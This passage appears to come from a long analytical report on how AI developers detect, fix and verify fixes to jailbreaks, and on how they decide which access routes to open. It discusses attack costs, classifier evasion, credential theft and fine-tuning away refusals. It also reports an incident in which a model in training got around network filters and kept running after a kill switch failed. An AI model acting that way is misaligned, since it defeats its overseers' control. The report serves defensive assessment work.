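Given one example of each strategy, this defence cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and of the unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged over three models. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time when the classifier trained on the full set of generated examples, compared with 12% when it trained only on the observed examples.

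Cutting attacks by 93.6% still leaves some that work. If a jailbreak originally succeeded in half of all attempts, its variants would succeed in

0.5 × (1 − 0.936) = 3.2%

of attempts, or about one in 31. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, while a real attacker could study the new classifier and adapt to it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the defence might find ways to exploit it.

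The benchmark has two other limits as a measure of real response times. A developer can respond to a jailbreak only after noticing it, and Peng and colleagues assumed that a later review would reliably detect harmful answers. They also measured how many examples a defence needs, but not the hours needed for triage, testing and deployment. They add that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm, because even a quick fix would come too late.

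Even so, the result weakens one argument against accepting jailbreak reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google defends its approach by saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Making a model thoroughly robust may well take that long, but a developer can evidently train a classifier against a known class of attacks from very few examples.

Later work has tried to make the adaptation continuous. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for prompts unlike those in its training data and learns from them. Existing classifiers stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks they had not seen in training. AdaptiveGuard stopped 100% of its test attacks after a median of two updates. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, needed about twice as many under the same training method. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on ordinary data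 was 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard. Missed harmful prompts and false alarms both lower the F1 score, and 85% still allows many mistakes on a busy service.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how a jailbreak detector's accuracy changes over time. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms at 0.1%.

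The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, and it would fail against a completely new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Their data are from 2023, and attackers now have better automated tools, so a current classifier could well become outdated faster.

### Checking that the fix works

Anthropic reported that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. In a very small share, the model might still provide information, though the company believes it would not be enough to help an attacker. This result is good evidence about one technique, but it is not enough for a full verification.

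The company does not give the number of attempts, which determines how strongly the test supports the percentage. If testers tried the technique 300 times and it never worked, the true success rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of three. A test with 20 attempts could not support a claim that the classifier blocks 99% of them, even if it blocked all 20.

Testers should also try variants of the jailbreak that the engineers did not use for training. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, filters based on text patterns stopped most attacks like the examples used to build them but did much worse on variants. A developer that tested such a filter only on the reported prompt would wrongly close the case. The person who reported the jailbreak and someone who has never seen it should both get a chance to adapt it, because they will probably think of different changes.

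Ordinary software flaws pose the same problem. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch. In one case, the first patch limited how large a number could be, and the vendor later had to change the number's type too. In another, a new check on a device's name introduced another vulnerability. A new classifier rarely creates a security flaw of this kind, but its side effects need the same attention.

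The most likely side effect is that the classifier blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic admits that its new classifier does this during coding and debugging, but it gives no figure. To measure the increase, testers can run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% on a service with 10 million harmless requests a day. The fix then blocks

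(0.003 − 0.001) × 10,000,000 = 20,000

additional requests every day. That might be acceptable for a critical jailbreak and excessive for a minor one.

Testers first have to agree on what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic lists debugging, installing patches and analysing existing malware among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not intended to block, so a blocked debugging request is a false alarm. Testers should separately count low-risk requests that fall into the company's safety margin, such as requests to scan publicly accessible systems. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its reported false alarms by moving more uses into the margin.

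The same tests have to run on every access route, including the partner platforms, since a fix can take far longer to reach one product than another. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked how long fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took to reach Android. For monthly versions of Google's shared Android kernel, the median was 21.5 days, but 25.4% of the cases still lacked the fix after 60 days. For Google's Pixel phones, the median was 181 days, based on only eight cases. Classifiers on a few cloud platforms should be much quicker to update than phones, but testers still need to check by sending the jailbreak to each platform and recording the answer.

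A fix that passes on the first day should be tested again later. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that most incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel were discovered 50 to 200 days after the original fix, and one took 1,564 days. Those intervals may not apply to jailbreaks, which attackers can vary with a few words, but they suggest that a single retest after a week would miss many incomplete fixes. A reasonable schedule is to retest after a week, a month and six months, and whenever the developer changes the model or a classifier. If a close variant of the jailbreak works, the developer should reopen the old case and keep its original start date.

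Outside tests help because the developer doesn't choose the attacks. FAR.AI published its comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, four weeks after Fable 5 returned. None of its fixed attacks was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although many were for two of the other three models. The result is a useful general check on Fable 5's safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a variant of Amazon's narrower technique would work.

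Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* repeats such tests for each new model, using private questions. In November 2026, the company estimated that one attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical weapons and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. The tests are triggered by new releases, so they may miss a classifier update between releases.

### Medians, slow cases and open cases

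With enough time stamps, a developer can check its actual response times against the limit it promised. The median shows how long a typical case takes, but not how long the slow cases take. The slow cases matter most because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that keeps working. The developer should also publish the share of cases that met the limit and the longest response time.

Cases that are still open are also easy to leave out, because they have no final response time. Suppose a developer promises a verified fix within 10 days and receives ten reports of serious jailbreaks. It fixes eight, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 15 days. The other two have been open for 40 and 75 days.

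| Measure | Without the two open cases | With all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.5 days | 7 days |
| Fixed within 10 days | 7 of 8 (88%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Mean | 6.5 days | At least 16.7 days |
| Slowest | 15 days | At least 75 days |

Leaving out the two cases lowers the share of jailbreaks that missed the limit from three in ten to one in eight. The median barely changes, so a developer that publishes only the median can look almost equally good with or without them.

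But an open case isn't always late. Suppose the case open for 40 days had instead arrived 7 days ago. It would be unfair to count it as a failure and misleading to drop it. Medical researchers face this problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as they observed it.

Here, five of the ten cases closed by day 6, so half remained open. The 7-day-old case then leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what will happen to it next. Of the four remaining cases, one closed on day 8, and of the three after that, one closed on day 9. The estimated share still open after 10 days is therefore

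5/10 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 25%.

Dropping the new case would give 22%, and counting it as late would give 30%.

A good record is also weak evidence when there are few cases. A developer that responded within its time limit in all ten cases could still have a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10), the same calculation as for red-teaming tests that find nothing). One year of reports will rarely be enough to show that a developer meets its limit 95% of the time.

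Cases should be grouped by the severity rating they had when the report arrived, with any later change noted, so that a developer cannot make a late response count as on time by lowering the rating. Comparisons between years also need care, because, as Tom's Hardware points out, a score of zero in the Frontier Model Forum's framework probably won't mean the same in 2028 as in 2026.

None of these figures includes jailbreaks that nobody reported. A developer can estimate their number by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose its monitoring team finds 20 different jailbreaks in a year, outside researchers report 15, and 5 are on both lists. The monitors found a third of the researchers' jailbreaks. If they found a third of all jailbreaks, the total would be

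20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60,

of which 30 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous jailbreaks tend to end up on both lists and careful attackers avoid both.

Piet and colleagues tested a way to find some of these jailbreaks in ordinary traffic. Their system separates a suspicious prompt into the jailbreak and the harmful request, then tries the jailbreak with other requests known to be harmful. If the model answers them, the jailbreak works. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this system missed 4.1% of attacks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector did not recognise. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

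### Drills with planted jailbreaks

Drills are the best way to measure detection time because the developer's own testers act as the attackers, so the developer knows when a jailbreak was first used. It rarely knows this in a real case. Drills also give a company that receives few serious reports enough cases for useful statistics.

A safe way to plant a jailbreak is to create a gap in the classifier that works only for the testers' accounts. Holding back a newly discovered jailbreak instead, to see whether the response team notices it, leaves customers' accounts exposed during the drill. The testers should use harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous requests, and one person outside the response team should be able to end the exercise at any time.

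Some drills should begin with misuse and no report, to test the monitors. Others should begin with a report through the public channel, written as an unknown researcher might write it, with the model version missing or the prompt unclear. The response team should not know the date. Some drills should start on a Saturday night, and some should run on a partner's platform, where the developer needs outside help. If the team hasn't noticed a planted jailbreak by the end of the drill, the case counts as open and stays in the statistics.

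The team also has to carry out the containment, at least on the testers' accounts, because a planned measure may fail in use. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes such a failure at OpenAI in September 2026, when a model in training got around network filters. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it. This was not a jailbreak, but a developer that recorded only the time to acknowledgement would have counted the response as a success.

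Drills will probably make responses look somewhat faster than they would be in real cases, because employees know roughly what their colleagues monitor and may unconsciously choose familiar attacks. Outside red-teamers can design some of the jailbreaks to reduce this bias. The published record should report drills and real cases separately, since many easy drills could otherwise hide a few slow responses to real attackers.

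### What developers publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that policymakers and the public still have little view of how quickly developers respond. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. He reports that they listen to its findings but dispute the severity, set the timetable for fixes themselves and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 case is unusually detailed for a single incident, but it lacks the dates needed to calculate a response time.

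Legal risk may be one reason developers don't publish these figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its model's risks because the record could later help people sue it for negligence. A log showing that a critical report went unread for six days would be such a record. The developers that publish voluntarily may therefore be mostly those with little to hide, and an assessor should treat missing figures as a reason to ask for the logs in confidence.

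Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would publish how often researchers find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are, and how long the fixes take. For fixes, it should follow the format of *Aftershock* and give the share of cases still open after several fixed periods, such as 1, 7, 30 and 90 days. It should also report when the measurement starts and ends, the number of rejected reports, and the results of drills.

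Publishing these totals reveals little to attackers, but an entry such as "one critical jailbreak, open for 12 days" could encourage them to look for it. The developer can withhold details of open cases until it has contained them, provided an outside body sees the full list in the meantime.

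## Deciding which routes to open

For each route, the assessor now has estimates of the resources a successful attack requires, the help it gives the attacker, and the time the developer needs to detect and fix a jailbreak. The developer can then open the route to everyone, open it only to vetted users, delay it until engineers fix a particular weakness, or not offer it for this model.

### Why the cheapest route sets the risk

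A developer may be tempted to average the results over all routes, perhaps weighted by the number of customers on each. That average describes an attacker who picks a route the way an ordinary customer does. Someone planning serious harm will look for the route where useful help is cheapest, and strong safeguards elsewhere won't slow them down. The developer should therefore compare its safety limit with

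C = the lowest attack cost among the open routes that give enough help.

If the developer opens another route with an attack cost of c, C becomes the smaller of C and c. Opening a route therefore can't raise C, so a very safe chat app never makes up for a weak fine-tuning service. A chat app doesn't lower C if its jailbroken answers are too poor to use, however easily people can jailbreak it.

This argument assumes that attackers know which route is cheapest, and many will not. Suppose an attack costs $60,000 through the API and $2,000 through the fine-tuning service, but only one attacker in ten knows about the service's weakness. The risk is lower than if all ten knew. But researchers publish many of these attacks, and the other nine could learn about this one from a single post, so a developer can't count on their ignorance for long.

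A vetted-user programme is a more important exception, because it can make an open route safer. If virologists depend on the public API, the developer has to let a lot of virology through, and an attack might cost only $20,000. Once the virologists have moved to a vetted programme, the developer can tighten the public classifier without disrupting their work and raise that cost to $60,000. If stealing a vetted account costs $40,000, C rises from $20,000 to $40,000. This gain depends on tightening the public classifier, since opening the programme without doing so only gives attackers another target.

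In other ways, C can understate the risk. An attacker might use the public API for background and a stolen vetted account for the few questions that the public classifier blocks, which could cost less than using either route alone. C also doesn't measure how many attackers a route reaches. A public API and a programme for 150 organisations can have the same attack cost but very different numbers of people attempting an attack.

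### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous task. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model can do it and argues that the safeguards keep the risk tolerable. A developer that releases weights needs an inability case, since users can remove the safeguards.

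*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a control case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would give meaningful help with a large-scale attack if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year. The attackers are novices with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 each, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

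The developer first measures how much effort the safeguards add for an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project, and red-teamers try to get them answered in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the answer without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.

Banning red-teamers' accounts would waste their time and make the results erratic, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. The penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Red-teamers earn bonuses for success, own no shares in the company, and have a budget to buy jailbreaks wherever a novice could.

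The developer then converts these curves into risk with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant and with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

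The safeguards enter the model as a delay. Suppose a novice can make Q useful requests a day to the assistant without safeguards, and needs an extra E(r) days to get r requests past them. The same progress now takes longer:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

In an example with invented numbers, ten attackers try each year, of whom six give up after 60 days and four after 180. Evading the safeguards takes two extra days for every day of useful work, so attackers achieve in 60 days what would have taken 20 without safeguards, and in 180 days what would have taken 60.

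| Situation | Chance of success after 60 days | Chance of success after 180 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.014 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 2% | 0.14 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.052 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 0.126 successes a year, or about one every 8 years. With them it adds 0.038, about one every 26 years. Most of the remaining uplift comes from the four persistent attackers, so the answer depends heavily on how many people would keep going for six months, which is very hard to estimate. (Readers who check the formulas in the paper should know that the one for risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

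Response time matters because safeguards can weaken after launch, so red-teaming continues while the model is deployed. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they show how to check it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because novices still need time to finish their projects. With the example settings, it takes three months to cross the limit, so a one-month response is fast enough.

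This test is looser than one that bases the response time on the fastest credible attacker. Average risk can stay under the limit for three months even if one attacker who was already far along succeeds in the second week. For the most severe harms, a developer should have to pass both tests.

### Objections to the safety case

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They admit some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can set each one cautiously.

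That is harder for some assumptions than for others. In the simulation, a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. But a well-publicised one could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and a cautious developer would have to guess how many.

The example also depends on the developer retraining its classifiers every 24 hours. Experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so one jailbreak yields only a few useful answers before the retraining blocks it. But an attacker could collect a hundred answers on the first day, so the developer needs evidence that most of the questions can't be asked that early.

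Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fits poorly where a few requests can cause great harm, or where harm comes faster than the developer can respond. They leave fast threats as an open question, so the approach suits a months-long biological project much better than a two-day cyberattack. It is also hard to write a representative set of requests for a field with many different ways to cause harm. Much of the evidence is expert judgement, and a developer that makes every judgement very cautiously may raise false alarms about models that are safe enough.

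The case is also limited to the assistant's API. One of its claims is that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Customers of a fine-tuning service can remove the refusal training, so the claim is false there. A developer with several routes needs a separate case for each, plus an argument that the attacks on all routes together stay below the limit.

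Clymer and colleagues respond to doubts about the numbers by arguing that an uncertain risk model is generally more helpful than none. This seems right as long as the developer publishes the inputs, because critics can then dispute a particular figure, such as the number of persistent attackers, and check whether changing it would change the decision.

### Four routes and four decisions

Suppose a developer has a new model whose helpful-only version gives serious help with a biological weapon, and nothing comparable is freely available. The numbers in this example are invented. The developer wants to stop lone attackers with up to $30,000. It counts help as "enough" if it is at least half of what the helpful-only version gives. An attacker needs the model for 30 days, and the developer wants to detect and fix any jailbreak within 15 days.

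A route that gives enough help has to pass two tests: an attack must cost more than $30,000, and detecting and fixing a jailbreak must take no more than 15 days in total. Both are necessary because once the first attacker has paid to find a jailbreak, later ones may get it for free.

| Route | Cost to attack | Help gained | Detection plus repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API with a strict biology classifier | $60,000 | 60% | 7 + 6 = 13 days | Open |
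| API without the biology classifier | $20 if public, $40,000 if vetted | 95% | 5 + 1 = 6 days | Open to vetted users |
| Fine-tuning service | $2,000 | 90% | 10 + 12 = 22 days | Delay |
| Released weights | $300 | 100% | No repair possible | Refuse |

The public API passes both tests only with the strict classifier. With the looser one, which let the virologists work, an attack cost $20,000 and the route would have failed. The developer therefore has to open the vetted programme at the same time, or accept that virologists will lose access.

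Without the biology classifier, an attacker on a public API would only have to pay for an account. Vetting raises the cost to $40,000, because the attacker has to deceive the reviewers or steal an employee's credentials. The developer can fix a breach quickly by suspending the organisation's access. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed to judge such organisations on their overall trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use of the model would be.

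The fine-tuning service fails both tests. "Delay" is an honest decision only if the developer specifies what has to change. It could add a probe trained on encoded data and have people review the first jobs from each new customer. If new tests then showed an attack cost of $45,000 and a total response time of 14 days, the service could open. If nobody has a plan to reach those figures, the decision should be "refuse".

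The released weights also fail both tests. A smaller model, or one that never learned the dangerous material, might pass, but it would need its own assessment.

Averaging would have hidden all this. Suppose the developer opened all four routes, with vetting on the second, and 90% of use was on the public API, 1% in the vetted programme, 4% on the fine-tuning service and 5% through downloads. The average attack cost would be

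0.90 × $60,000 + 0.01 × $40,000 + 0.04 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $300 ≈ $54,500,

comfortably above the limit, while the attacker paid $300.

The passing grades also depend on uncertain estimates. If stealing a vetted account costs 30% less than the red team thought, the programme falls below the limit. If detection on the public API takes 10 days instead of 7, the total is 16 days and the route fails. A careful developer would ask for more margin or open these routes to a few customers first. A group with a million dollars could afford every attack in the table. For such groups, the developer would need a separate calculation that counts only help, detection and repair.

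In November 2026, OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company first offered it to select customers in its Daybreak Red tier, with all approved customers to follow within weeks. On the same day, it gave the whole tier GPT-5.6 Cyber, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. That capability has substantial benefits, but a thief with one customer's credentials could use it too.

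### What the frameworks require

The three companies' frameworks all include some review before a release, but they separate the routes only roughly.

| Company | Condition for a release | Distinctions between routes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk assessment that weighs risks against benefits | Trusted users can be exempt from classifiers; an officer reviews major deployment partnerships | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
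| OpenAI | A safety review at each stage | Research, internal use and external release | Company reviewers, with possible oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Approval of a safety case for models with critical capabilities | General availability and large internal rollouts | A corporate governance body |

Anthropic's rule on deployment used to be firmer. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it could deploy a model that had passed a dangerous capability threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay deployment only for "highly capable" models and only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it says it may also pause in other cases.

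The current policy has one useful safeguard. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models already create similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Outside review is more limited. Anthropic requires it only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, or when the Trust requests it. "Highly capable" refers to automating AI research, so the ability to help novices make biological weapons doesn't trigger outside review by itself. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

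OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. That is the right question, but a chat app and a fine-tuning service are both external, so an assessor should ask whether each had its own review. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so an assessor should also find out whether either did.

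OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to confirm internally, and show externally, that safeguards are sufficient. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance is required. OpenAI may address this in the next version, which it was preparing in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

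Google DeepMind (2025) set the clearest condition for a public launch in version 2.0 of its framework, which allows general availability only if the governance body approves the safety case. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company later extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models above certain capability thresholds. This is an improvement, but the company still judges its own case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticises the framework's thin governance section and limited external accountability.

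The EU Code of Practice adds some of the missing outside scrutiny, because its signatories usually need independent evaluators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. A developer deciding which routes to open should check what the evaluators tested. A favourable report based on the public API supports opening that API, but the developer should not use it to justify a fine-tuning service.

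Embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's, could check more of this. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Their first priorities are monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment. These priorities cover internal use well, but to check the other routes, evaluators would also need records of launch decisions, including any the company reversed.

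### What should reopen the assessment

A launch decision applies to a particular model with particular safeguards and users. Developers should reopen the decision whenever a change could make attacks easier, give attackers more help or slow the response to an attack.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New tuning option, such as custom graders or longer training | Fine-tuning tests, with the option at its extremes |
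| Loosened classifier or different fallback model | Red-teaming in that field on every affected route |
| New cloud partner | Tests of every safeguard on the partner's platform, and a response drill there |
| Zero data retention for more customers | Estimate of detection time |
| New tools for agents | Agent tests and the ratings of known jailbreaks |
| Large expansion of a vetted programme | Attempts to pass the vetting or use stolen credentials |
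| Missed response limit | The time calculation for that route |
| Newly published attack, or new evidence of capability | Attack costs or uplift on all routes |

The developer can test its planned changes before making them, but it can't control when a new attack is published. If a quick estimate puts the cost of a newly published attack below the limit, the developer should restrict the affected route.

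New evidence can change a decision even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company first thought Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then concluded after more evaluations that it did. That level required stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's current triggers for a new public analysis would miss several changes in the table. Anthropic promises to publish one between its regular Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new fine-tuning service for an existing model would meet neither condition, so the public might wait up to six months for an analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer should catch a new cloud partner sooner when reviewing major contracts, but Anthropic need not publish the results of that review.

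Small changes can also add up without any one of them seeming to justify new tests. If each change to the public API in the example lowers the cost of an attack by 5%, fourteen of them reduce it from $60,000 to

$60,000 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ $29,300,

which is below the limit. The developer therefore needs a full reassessment at fixed intervals as well. Anthropic lengthened its interval for capability tests from three months to six in 2024, because the shorter one had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Six months seems reasonable for a full reassessment, provided that the changes in the table still trigger their own tests in between.
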